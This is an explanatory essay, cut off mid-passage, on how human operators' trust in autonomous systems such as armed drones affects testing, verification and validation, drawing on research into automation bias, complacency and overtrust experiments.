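# Operator trust and the testing, verification and validation of autonomous systems

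## What calibrated trust means and what testing is meant to show

Autonomous systems are machines that pursue a goal for a time without a person steering them. Many still have a human supervisor, such as a soldier at a console or the driver of a self-driving car, and the results depend on both the machine and how much the supervisor trusts it. Supervisors let errors through when they trust the machine too much, and discard its good work or switch it off when they trust it too little. Before such a system enters service, engineers and officials put it through test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) to find out what it does and whether it is fit for use. Trust matters to them because the supervisor's behaviour affects the outcome and can change between the test range and the field.

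An armed drone illustrates the differences between automation, autonomy and artificial intelligence. It flies over an area, identifies vehicles with its cameras and proposes some of them as targets, and an operator at a ground station approves or rejects each proposal. Some of its functions, such as holding a set altitude, are only automated. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines automation broadly, as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. The drone is autonomous to the extent that its software chooses the route and what to look at next without human direction. The two categories overlap, since Lee and See's definition of automation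 includes machines that make decisions. Artificial intelligence is one means of building an autonomous system, but a drone could run on hand-written rules with no machine learning.

The distinction affects how widely the evidence applies. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a review of trust in military human-machine teams, found that much of the research concerns automated systems or older rule-based software, and notably less of it concerns autonomy or AI. A result about autopilots may therefore not hold for the drone.

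### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The drone operator wants to hit enemy vehicles and spare everyone else, but she cannot tell from a grainy picture whether a truck is military, and a wrong strike kills people. She would not need trust if she could identify the truck herself or if a mistake did not matter.

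Reliance is what she then does, whether she accepts the proposal, checks it, overrides it or switches the system off. Not everyone separates reliance from trust. The most widely used definition when Lee and See wrote, that of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, made trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and some researchers have defined it as behaviour. Lee and See object that this confuses trust with the other influences on behaviour. They borrow a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behaviour, with other influences entering along the way. The operator may approve a proposal she doubts because she has ten seconds and three other screens to watch, or reject one she believes because her rules of engagement require a second source. A log of her approvals therefore records reliance and is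 only indirect evidence of trust.

Trustworthiness is a property of the drone. The Department of Defense puts effective performance first, and adds safety, security, reliability, the capacity to report problems that the system cannot handle, and the ability of people to understand and control it. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) also includes the operator's behaviour. It defines a system as trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well and does nothing undesirable when employed correctly, and that the people meant to work with it will dependably employ it correctly. Under this definition, a drone that makes excellent proposals is not trustworthy if its screen is so cluttered that crews approve the wrong ones. The operator's behaviour does matter, but including it in the definition makes it harder to judge whether an operator's trust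 matches the drone's trustworthiness, because that trustworthiness then depends partly on the operator. It is simpler to reserve the term for the drone's own properties and measure the joint performance of operator and drone separately.

An operator's trust can also have different grounds. Lee and See sort these into performance (the drone's record of right and wrong proposals), process (how the software arrives at its proposals) and purpose (what the designers built it for, and whether it is now being used for that). They report that trust tends to be stable when it has several grounds and fragile when it has only one, though the research they cite for this concerns trust between people. A test report mostly provides information about performance.

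### Too much trust and too little

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the current conditions. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, while undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of them.

Calibrated trust must match the system's capability in the conditions at hand, not only on average. Suppose that the drone's proposals are right 95 times in 100 over open desert and 65 times in 100 over towns, and that the operator treats them as right 80 times in 100 everywhere. If half the proposals come from each setting, her trust is exactly correct on average, but she undertrusts the drone in the desert and overtrusts it in the towns, where the civilians are. Lee and See would say that her trust has poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. They also describe specificity, the degree to which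 trust attaches to particular functions and moments. An operator with highly specific trust might accept the drone's proposals about tanks but doubt those about pickup trucks, and doubt them more as the light faded.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define misuse as overreliance on automation, which can produce failures of monitoring and biased decisions, and disuse as the neglect or underuse of automation. According to Lee and See, overtrust may lead to misuse, and distrust to disuse. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation.

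According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse commonly comes from false alarms, often because nobody considered how rare real events are when setting the alarm. Suppose the drone's software recognises 90 per cent of genuine targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of all other vehicles. On a test range where 500 vehicles in 1,000 are targets, it makes 450 correct proposals and 25 wrong ones, so about 95 per cent of its proposals are right. Over a province where 10 vehicles in 1,000 are targets, the same software makes 9 correct proposals and about 50 wrong ones, so only about 15 per cent are right. An operator who trusts the software as much as she did on the range will at first believe far too many proposals, and after a week of false ones she may stop looking at any of them.

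Automation bias, which is narrower than overtrust, is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine fails to report. An operator makes an error of commission if she approves a strike on a truck while the video shows a family climbing out of it, and an error of omission if she overlooks a tank because the software drew no box around it. Researchers use the term loosely. Konaev and colleagues apply it to excessive trust in general, while *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses it to mean a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which raises the risk of error when people favour the system's output despite contradictory information.

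An operator who judges a drone's reliability accurately may still miss its mistakes if they also have two radios to answer. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the empirical studies and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Complacency affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it.

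### What each kind of testing can establish

Testing in the narrow sense means running the drone under known conditions and recording what happens. Testers might fly it fifty times over a range with trucks, tanks and decoys in known positions. In evaluation, they use the record to judge whether 90 per cent recognition is good enough, what explains the misses, and whether the design is improving.

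Verification checks the drone against its specification. If the contract requires it to recognise tanks at three kilometres in daylight, test flights under those conditions will show whether it does. Validation checks whether the drone does what its users need in the conditions of real use. A drone can pass one and fail the other. For example, it might meet a specification that does not mention tractors, then mistake tractors for tanks in a province full of them.

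Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system. It is meant to find faults and show whether the design meets its technical requirements. For the drone, it might involve company staff at the controls and a software engineer on the line. Operational testing comes closer to service. Ordinary crews fly realistic missions, and evaluators judge whether the drone is effective and suitable with such crews operating it. The two stages do not correspond exactly to verification and validation, since developmental tests can include soldiers and operational tests can check a number in the specification. But typical operators often join testing late, which is awkward if Tate is right that the way people and machine work together poses design problems that later changes to training or displays cannot in general solve.

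Evidence from all these activities needs to be organised into an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or fit for a stated use. Tate regards TEVV as the activity that produces the evidence. A case for the drone might claim that crews will reject nearly all wrong proposals, and a sceptical reader could ask which trial supports the claim and which crews took part. Some designs also use runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches the system in operation and hands control to a simpler, trusted backup before the system crosses a safety limit. If the drone strays towards a border, for instance, a plain return-home routine takes over.

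How much the operator can improve or worsen the outcome depends on her place in the loop. With a human in the loop, the drone cannot fire until she approves the target. With a human on the loop, it fires unless she intervenes. With the human out of the loop, nobody takes part while it acts, so the only human decision is whether to launch it. Overreliance therefore takes the form of a hasty approval in the first case, a failure to intervene in the second, and in the third a commander's decision to launch, made hours earlier on the strength of a test report. A single drone may switch between these modes in one flight, and the Department of Defense wants testers to examine the switches, including cases in which an expected intervention never comes. Being in the loop doesn't guarantee control, either. Kahn and colleagues warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control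 an AI system.

### Where trust and testing meet

Test results should inform the operator's trust. A crew that knows the drone does well over desert and badly over towns can adjust its trust to the terrain. Tate denies, however, that test data alone will calibrate trust. A commander needs assurance, by which he means enough justified confidence to authorise the drone's use. An operator needs to rely on the drone appropriately, which depends on the interface, training and familiarity as well as on test results. Tate also rejects the common phrase "building in" trust, because trust is not an attribute of the machine that developers can engineer alone. Konaev and colleagues take a milder view, treating features such as transparency and explanations as necessary but not sufficient. Tate's argument is conceptual, and he reports no trial in which crews received sound test data and still misjudged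 the system. This could happen with the drone, however, because its 95 per cent figure from the test range is accurate but would badly mislead a crew operating it over the province.

The operator is also being tested. A strike needs both a proposal from the system and the operator's approval, so the number of wrong strikes depends on the detection rate as well as the number of wrong proposals. The detection rate is the share of the system's failures that the operator notices and corrects in time. If a drone makes 50 wrong proposals and the operator catches 45, her detection rate is 90 per cent and five wrong strikes go ahead. At a detection rate of 60 per cent, 20 go ahead. Trust can affect this rate, so wary operators in a trial and comfortable operators in a long campaign may get quite different results with identical machines.

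Testers and safety supervisors can also overtrust the system under test. A safety pilot who sits ready to take over a drone has the most monotonous form of the operator's job, in which nothing goes wrong for long stretches and then something does for a few seconds. Tate holds that a self-driving car cannot be trustworthy if it demands sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. He also quotes a remark, from press coverage of a fatal crash of an Uber car on a test drive, on how badly people monitor a task they are not engaged in. Experts are prone to complacency too, so a tester's skill is no obvious protection. This argument infers from operators to testers, and direct findings about test crews would be better evidence. If it holds, overtrust can distort test results as well as endanger bystanders. When failures are recorded only if the supervisor steps in, a missed failure that happens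 to cause no harm is left out, and the record overstates the drone's reliability.

The evidence must therefore show when a test of the machine, or of machine and operator together, predicts performance in service. Testing the machine alone does not measure the detection rate, and testing the pair measures it only for the crews, failures and days tested. Tate gives a medical example in which a test of the pair misled. Software for reading scans helped physicians identify cancers in controlled experiments that tested the two together. In clinical practice it raised costs without improving cancer detection, and in some cases patients' outcomes were worse. Tate repeats the explanation that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. The paper he cites for that effect appeared seven years before the clinical study, so it cannot have examined that study's data. Other differences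 may account for the gap, such as the rarity of cancer in ordinary screening.

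## Theory: how operator trust changes what a test result means

An official who approves the drone based on a trial assumes that its failure rate and its crew's detection rate will both hold in service. The failure rate may hold if the terrain and targets resemble those on the range, but the detection rate can drift because the operator's trust keeps changing for as long as she uses the system.

### How trust changes with use

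Trust is well calibrated only if it matches the capability of each of a machine's functions and changes as that capability changes. People did distinguish between functions in two laboratory studies that Lee and See review, where a fault in one automatic controller did not lower their trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

Keeping trust up to date is harder. A time-series analysis by Lee and Moray showed that a fault lowers trust most at once, and that the effect then fades exponentially. Their equation accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance. The time constant of the curve measures how quickly trust adjusts to changes in the machine's performance, so an operator with a long time constant may still rely on a drone based on how it performed last week.

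Failures also affect trust more than successes do. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) draws this finding from several earlier experiments. In an influential one from 1992, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and a pump developed faults on trials 26 and 40. Later work, summarised by Lee and See, suggests that the predictability of a fault matters as much as its size. A small fault with erratic results reduced trust more than a large but constant error, because operators could learn to work around the constant one. Trust also holds up better when a machine starts out reliable and gets worse than when it starts badly and improves. Two crews could therefore see the same number of failures in a trial and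 leave it with different levels of trust.

In a 2015 review of experiments on trust in automation, Hoff and Bashir sort the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on the setting and the person's state at the time, including workload, risk and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system, first from its reputation and then from using it.

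Lee and See report findings that show why testers cannot treat these layers as one quantity. In one experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4 per cent of automation failures, against 18.7 per cent for low scorers, so a trusting disposition need not mean careless monitoring. In a study of a navigation aid, errors reduced drivers' trust more in a city they knew, where they were confident of finding their own way. False alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they were counteracted the effect. Testers can recruit a crew whose dispositions resemble those of service crews, and they can imitate the workload, but a two-week trial cannot reproduce what a crew learns in two years.

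### The threshold for taking over

A gradual change in trust can produce a sudden change in behaviour. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, give a mathematical account of how. Trust after the *n*th step is

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B(n) + ε(n)

where B(n) is the operator's current belief about the machine's capability, s sets how fast her trust follows her belief, and ε(n) is a random fluctuation. Her self-confidence follows an equation of the same form, driven by her belief about her own skill at manual control. Her preference for automation is her trust minus her self-confidence. She hands over control when the preference rises above a threshold θ, and takes it back when the preference drops below −θ. Between the two she carries on as before.

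In an invented example of the resulting delay, the operator's trust is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, her self-confidence is 0.6, and θ and s are both 0.1. The drone then moves to a province where its capability is only 0.3, and she realises this immediately. Without random fluctuation, her trust moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards 0.3 with each proposal. It falls below 0.5, the point at which she takes over, on the eleventh proposal. A tester who stopped after ten would record no interventions and might conclude that she was content with the drone.

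Recovery is even slower if the operator can judge the automation only while using it. In Gao and Lee's model, once she switches such a machine off, her belief about it drifts back towards her initial belief, whether or not engineers have since repaired it. Lee and See suggest that being unable to observe the automation easily may be one reason why trust doesn't fully recover when reliability improves. This could also make small initial differences in trust grow. One operator uses the automation, sees it work and trusts it more, while a slightly warier colleague stays on manual control and learns nothing about it, so the average of their trust levels would not represent either operator.

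Gao and Lee compared their model with a controlled experiment and found that it reproduced the inertia of trust and the abrupt switches in reliance. Both patterns were already known, so the agreement supports the model less than a successful new prediction would. The basic equation also gives successes and failures equal weight, although failures have been found to affect trust more. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, address this by using one set of coefficients when the machine performs above a chosen level and another when it performs below it. They fitted the model to data from 51 volunteers who supervised simulated robots searching for survivors. The volunteers chose how widely the robots spread out. A wide formation covered the ground faster but was less likely to confirm a survivor. They fitted separate models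 to individuals, to clusters of similar people and to the whole group, and thought that the cluster version might let a system track its supervisor's trust with few questionnaires.

Researchers have looked for the reliability below which trust drops rapidly, but nobody has found a threshold that holds for every system. The estimates that Lee and See collect run from 60 to 90 per cent, depending on the system and the context. A test team would have to find the threshold for its own drone and crews.

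### What happens when the machine improves

Operators may monitor highly trusted automation less often, as Lee and See note, and their trust can then go on growing through occasional faults that they do not see. The effect on safety is a matter of arithmetic. Let f be the machine's failure rate, d the detection rate, and a the wrong-override rate, meaning the share of the machine's correct outputs that the operator overrides by mistake. Then, for each engagement,

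team error = f(1 − d) + (1 − f)a

The first term counts machine failures that the operator fails to catch, and the second counts correct outputs that she turns into errors. The table gives the first term for four cases. The figures are illustrative and do not come from a trial.

| Case | f | d | Uncaught failures per engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.002 |
| Better machine, same vigilance | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.0002 |
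| Better machine, vigilance lost | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0009 |
| Slightly worse than promised, vigilance lost | 0.003 | 0.1 | 0.0027 |

Suppose that engineers cut a system's failures from 100 in 10,000 engagements to 10. Crews caught 80% of failures with the old software, and testers assume they will still do so, so they predict that uncaught failures will fall from 20 to 2. If crews come to trust the new software so much that they catch only one failure in ten, 9 will go uncaught, which is 4.5 times the prediction but still fewer than before. If the software also turns out to fail 30 times in 10,000 engagements rather than 10, 27 failures will go uncaught, 7 more than with the old software.

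The share of failures that operators miss rises from 0.2 to 0.9, a factor of 4.5, so the new machine must fail less than 1/4.5 as often as the old one (f below about 0.0022) to reduce the rate of missed failures. The share can rise by at most a factor of 1/(1 − d), where d is the share of failures the crew caught in the original test. The forecast can therefore be further wrong when the test crew is more vigilant. The maximum factor is 5 for a crew that caught 80 per cent of failures and 100 for a crew that caught 99 per cent.

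Growing trust may also reduce the second term. Suppose that operators of the old machine wrongly override 5 correct proposals in 1,000, and that trusting operators of the new one override only 1. Total team error is then about 70 in 10,000 with the old machine and, in the table's worst case, about 37 with the new one. The total nearly halves, but uncaught failures rise by a third. Whether this is an improvement depends on the harm each error does, since a wrongly rejected proposal may let a tank escape and an uncaught failure may kill a family. If testers report only the total, the commander cannot weigh one kind of error against the other.

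The operator is not necessarily at fault when her detection rate falls. Lee and See mention Moray's argument that reduced monitoring can be optimal when it balances the time and effort of looking against the probability of a failure. If only one proposal in a thousand is wrong and she has two radios to answer, checking every proposal closely could be a poor use of her time. The test forecast may still be wrong even if her choice is reasonable.

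An upgrade could lower the detection rate d even if the crew trusted the new software no more than the old. Engineers tend to remove the obvious mistakes first, so the failures that remain may be ones that people also find hard to spot.

Testers can also get a misleading result by applying the formula to averages. For example, the drone's proposals are wrong 5 times in 100 over desert and 35 times in 100 over towns. If half of all proposals come from each setting, the average failure rate is 20 per cent. If the operator, whose trust has poor resolution, catches 90 per cent of the wrong proposals over desert and 50 per cent over towns, testers who stage equal numbers of failures in both settings will measure a detection rate of 70 per cent. Multiplying the 20 per cent failure rate by the 30 per cent missed gives 6 uncaught failures in 100 proposals. The true figure is 9, because most failures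 occur over towns, where she is less likely to catch them.

### How many trials the numbers require

To show that f is below 0.001, testers can run the machine repeatedly and check that it never fails. If the true rate were 0.001, the chance of n clean trials in a row would be 0.999 to the power n, which drops below 5 per cent at about 3,000 trials. That many clean trials would therefore support the claim at 95 per cent confidence. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700. Even a machine that fails on average once in 2,000 trials, half the maximum rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure.

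For the most demanding systems, the tests become impractically long, as Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). By the same arithmetic, showing that software fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340 years on a thousand computers. Kalra and Paddock applied the reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). To show with 95 per cent confidence that such cars kill no more often than American drivers, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars, running day and night at 25 miles an hour, about twelve and a half years. If engineers change the software in the meantime, the miles already driven are evidence about the old version.

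Measuring d takes fewer trials but more people. An operator who has been surprised by a failure will probably watch more closely afterwards, so each person supplies only one clean observation. The standard sample-size formula for a proportion, 1.96² × d(1 − d) / 0.1², gives the number of people needed to estimate d within 10 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. In the worst case, d = 0.5, this is about 96. If testers want separate rates for new crews and crews with six months' experience, they need about 96 people from each group.

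A collapse in vigilance is much easier to detect. If the true detection rate is still 0.8, the chance that three or fewer operators out of ten catch the failure is below one in a thousand. If the rate has dropped to 0.1, that chance is about 99 in 100. Testing ten experienced operators with one unexpected failure each could therefore reveal a drop large enough to overturn the forecast, though it would not give a precise estimate of the rate.

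At a failure rate of one in a thousand, testers would need an average of 96,000 engagements to see 96 natural failures, so in practice they stage failures. If they stage them often, the crew stops trusting the machine and the test no longer represents service, but staging them rarely makes the trial long and expensive. Staged failures may also be easier to notice than real ones. Butler and Finelli raised a similar problem about software that runs several separately written versions and takes a vote. Engineers can multiply the versions' failure rates together only if the versions fail independently, and for ultra-reliable systems they cannot test enough to show that. An operator is somewhat like a second version, and testers who multiply the machine's failure rate by the share of staged failures that operators miss are assuming that operators would miss real failures no more often than staged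 ones.

Officials have tended to rely on the operator to handle what testing doesn't cover. In *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) cite a Defense Science Board warning that exhaustive testing of autonomous systems would be prohibitively expensive, because the code keeps growing and many algorithms are nondeterministic. They add that civil airworthiness certification relies heavily on the remote pilot to deal with risks that arise in untested, uncertain environments. Testers have not measured f or d in those environments.

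Bainbridge described the human side of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including watching for failures the designers did not foresee. Yet even a motivated person cannot stay attentive to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour, and manual skills decay without practice. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. Lyons and colleagues propose training and testing operators in many different scenarios and giving them more information about what the system is trying to do. This would extend the evidence to more conditions but would not reduce the number of people needed in each. Tate sees a choice for the foreseeable future between fielding systems of unknown trustworthiness and accepting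 limits set by the available evidence.

### Is a reliability figure enough for trust?

The philosophers Roff and Danks doubt that even a perfect test report would give soldiers the kind of trust they need in an autonomous weapon. They make this case in a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, and in a 2018 article, "Trust but Verify". They consider weapons that select and engage targets without an operator, respond to changes in context and plan beyond an immediate goal. They distinguish thin trust, which rests on knowing *what* the trustee will do and works in familiar conditions, from thick trust, which rests on knowing *why* and extends to new conditions. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle or a truck, but they need thick trust in one another because the battlefield changes quickly and training cannot cover every case.

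Roff and Danks argue that an autonomous weapon fits neither pattern. It may do new things even in familiar conditions, so soldiers cannot easily predict its behavior. It has no human beliefs or reasons, so they are unlikely to know why it acts as it does. Roff and Danks conclude that more autonomy brings less trust, at least for weapons of the near future. In the formula, f is an average over the conditions tested, so a soldier in an untested valley has little reason to think it applies there.

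One reply is to use the weapon only in conditions for which evidence exists. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that unreliability affects how, when and where such weapons may be used but supports no blanket conclusion about them. A commander might allow the drone to propose targets over desert and forbid it over towns. This turns much of the problem back into one of thin trust, but it also makes the drone less useful, since Lyons and colleagues expect autonomy to be most valuable where uncertainty is high. *Principles into Practice* offers another reply, pointing to the British defence directive JSP 936, which requires assessment throughout a system's life. Continuing assessment will reveal that the drone has started to do badly, but too late to help the crew who first meet the new conditions.

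A stronger answer is that an operator can understand why a machine acts as it does even if the machine has no beliefs. Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions of its own but argue that it embodies its designers' intentions, so an operator can base her trust on how the software works and what it is for. If she knows that the recogniser depends on engine heat, she can expect it to have trouble with a tank that has been parked all night, even if no one tested that case. Her understanding will be incomplete, particularly with software that learns. Roff and Danks suggest ways to improve it: specialist handlers like those who work with military dogs, training with the whole unit from boot camp or on low-stakes missions, and a development process that teaches everyone involved what the weapon is and how to use it. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements of soldiers'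 trust. It shows that a single reliability figure is not enough to justify trust outside the tested conditions, but leaves open how much understanding would be enough.

In a more recent criticism of calibration research, *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) observe that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the two concepts are different. Researchers typically vary the quality of the AI's advice and count how often people follow it, which measures reliance.

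Confusing trust with reliance hardly affects the error rate, because d and a both count what operators do and the formula has no term for trust. But it does harm the forecast. To predict that d will fall as crews gain experience, researchers need to know that trust changed the crews' behaviour, rather than workload or a new shift pattern. They cannot separate these causes if they measure trust only by counting acceptances. They can address this by measuring trust and reliance separately and checking whether one predicts the other.

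Benk and Sokol also argue that calibration makes sense only in what decision theorists call small worlds, where someone can list the options and possible outcomes and say which answer was correct. In their example, a hiker in fog follows an AI's advice about which of two paths is shorter. The advice is right, but the path has no shelter, and when a storm breaks the hiker slips and suffers a head injury. Asking whether the hiker trusted the tool to the right degree misses most of what went wrong. Guo and colleagues offered a better formal definition of calibration in 2024, based on statistical decision theory, but Benk and Sokol answer that it works only when somebody has already defined the decision problem.

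A target-recognition trial nearly meets that condition. The testers place the vehicles on the range and know which are tanks, so they can score every proposal and override. In service, the crew must also decide whether to strike. If the drone correctly identifies a tank parked beside a hospital, the formula counts the proposal as a success and an operator's rejection of it as an error.

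## Experiments on how overtrust arises

If operators catch fewer failures as they come to trust a machine, forecasts based on testing have to account for it. Researchers have looked for this effect in laboratories for more than thirty years. They usually change one thing about the machine or the setting, such as how consistently the machine performs, and randomly assign people to the different versions. They can then attribute differences in behavior between the groups to that change, which investigators of real accidents can seldom do.

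### Monitoring automation that seldom changes

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency about automation harms performance. Across two experiments, 40 people used a desktop flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected was constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

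After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. For some people in the constant group, reliability was low throughout, so high reliability alone doesn't explain the result. Steady performance, good or bad, seems to have made people less watchful. But the effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and people then caught failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's later conclusion that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention.

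Engineers revise a drone's software often during development, so test crews work with a machine whose performance keeps changing, much like the variable routine in the experiment. Service crews may use a single version for months. If the laboratory result carries over, test crews will be more vigilant than service crews, and the detection rate measured in testing will be too high for crews in service. This is an extrapolation, since the routine in the experiment changed every ten minutes and a drone's software changes over weeks.

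People in this experiment also met repeated failures, whereas the operator of a mature system may wait months for the first one. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) studied automation that failed only once in a session. People who had other tasks were less likely to notice the failure than people who only monitored the automation. They were also less likely to notice it late in the session than early, so their detection declined within half an hour, without a long record of success by the automation.

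### Handing more of the decision to the machine

A drone can help its operator by picking out the video frames that contain vehicles, labelling a vehicle as a tank, recommending a strike or carrying one out. Researchers describe these as stages of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. The degree of automation rises when the machine takes on later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

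Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions within each experiment because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, and they gave tied ranks where a difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, between the degree of automation and each outcome, and averaged it across experiments.

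| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better results while everything worked and worse results when people suddenly had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall. Onnasch and colleagues also counted automation bias as a sign of poor situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what the system and its surroundings are doing. The averages show how consistently an outcome changed with automation but not how much it changed, and they hide disagreement between experiments. Of the nine experiments on breakdowns, five found the expected decline,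 three found practically no relation and one found an improvement.

The decline looked much steeper in the six experiments that compared machines that analyse information with machines that select actions. In these, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people stay aware of the situation when they choose actions themselves, and lose that awareness when the machine chooses for them. By this account, an operator is better prepared for a breakdown when the drone labels tanks than when it recommends strikes.

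However, only two of those six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is an average of two results. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of those researchers also wrote the meta-analysis. Problems at the boundary are plausible, but other laboratories need to confirm the number before a designer relies on it.

These experiments also involved only one kind of breakdown, in which the automation stopped and people resumed the task by hand. If a drone instead keeps making confident but wrong proposals, the operator must realise that something is wrong before she can respond.

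### Following a machine that is wrong

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on whether people would still follow a robot after seeing it perform badly. Twenty-six people first followed a guide robot in an ordinary navigation task, and the robot guided half of them badly. A few minutes later the researchers set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke, and the robot offered to show the way out. All 26 followed it. In further exploratory trials the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave safely by the way they had come in.

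Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor (*Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*) that the team had expected some people to trust the robot, but not everyone. The team's paper concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or show clearly when they are malfunctioning. Most machines cannot work perfectly, and a machine can show that it is malfunctioning only if it can detect its own errors.

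The result can be consistent with the evidence that failures reduce trust, because Robinette and colleagues observed what people did. A person's trust may have dropped after the bad guidance but stayed high enough for her to follow the robot, particularly with smoke in the corridor and no time to think. She may also have assumed that researchers would not lead her into real danger. Since everyone followed, the experiment cannot show whether the earlier failure affected trust. The sample was also small. If 13 people saw the poor guidance and all 13 followed, the result is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with as many as one person in five refusing.

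*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied overtrust in a simulated drone strike. In the first experiment, 135 people each completed 12 trials, after the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Each trial showed eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed with the participant's answer. The participant then chose again and decided whether to fire a missile.

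The robot's advice was random, and it disagreed with participants in half the trials, regardless of who was right. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and their decision about the missile in 61.9 per cent. When it agreed, they changed their identification in 1.2 per cent of cases. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but after the robot disagreed their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent, little better than guessing.

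When the advice contradicted them, people reversed wrong answers more readily than right ones. If their first answers were as accurate in the trials with disagreement as overall, the published figures imply that they abandoned about 53 per cent of their correct answers and 72 per cent of their incorrect ones. Those who kept their answer had been more confident in it (66 on a scale of 100) than those who changed it (49). People were also less likely to switch from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so the bad advice prevented strikes more easily than it caused them.

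By definition, these people overtrusted the robot, since its advice was worthless, but it is less clear whether they behaved unreasonably. The robot described itself as fallible, but nobody told them that it was guessing, and they never learned which answers were right. If a person is right 72% of the time and an independent adviser with the same accuracy disagrees with her, she has an even chance of being right. If she also underrates her own memory, as many participants may have done, changing her answer looks sensible. The experiment shows that people who are unsure will trust an untested machine at least as much as they trust themselves, but not that they would still do so after a week of seeing its mistakes.

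The robot's body made no difference to these results. In a second experiment, Holbrook and colleagues compared virtual robots that looked more or less human. People trusted the most humanlike robot modestly more than the least humanlike one. Reliance was more clearly related to perceived intelligence. People who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their decisions more often when it disagreed. But they gave those ratings after the task, so some may have judged the robot intelligent because they had already followed it.

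None of the participants had a human adviser, so the experiment can't separate deference to machines from deference to advice in general. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared robot and human advisers in a study of 62 US military cadets. For three months of a strategic studies course, 41 cadets worked with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one in a simulated command centre, on tasks such as validating targets. The cadets then had to choose, in an imaginary war, among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. After they made a first choice, their adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians to save all the soldiers.

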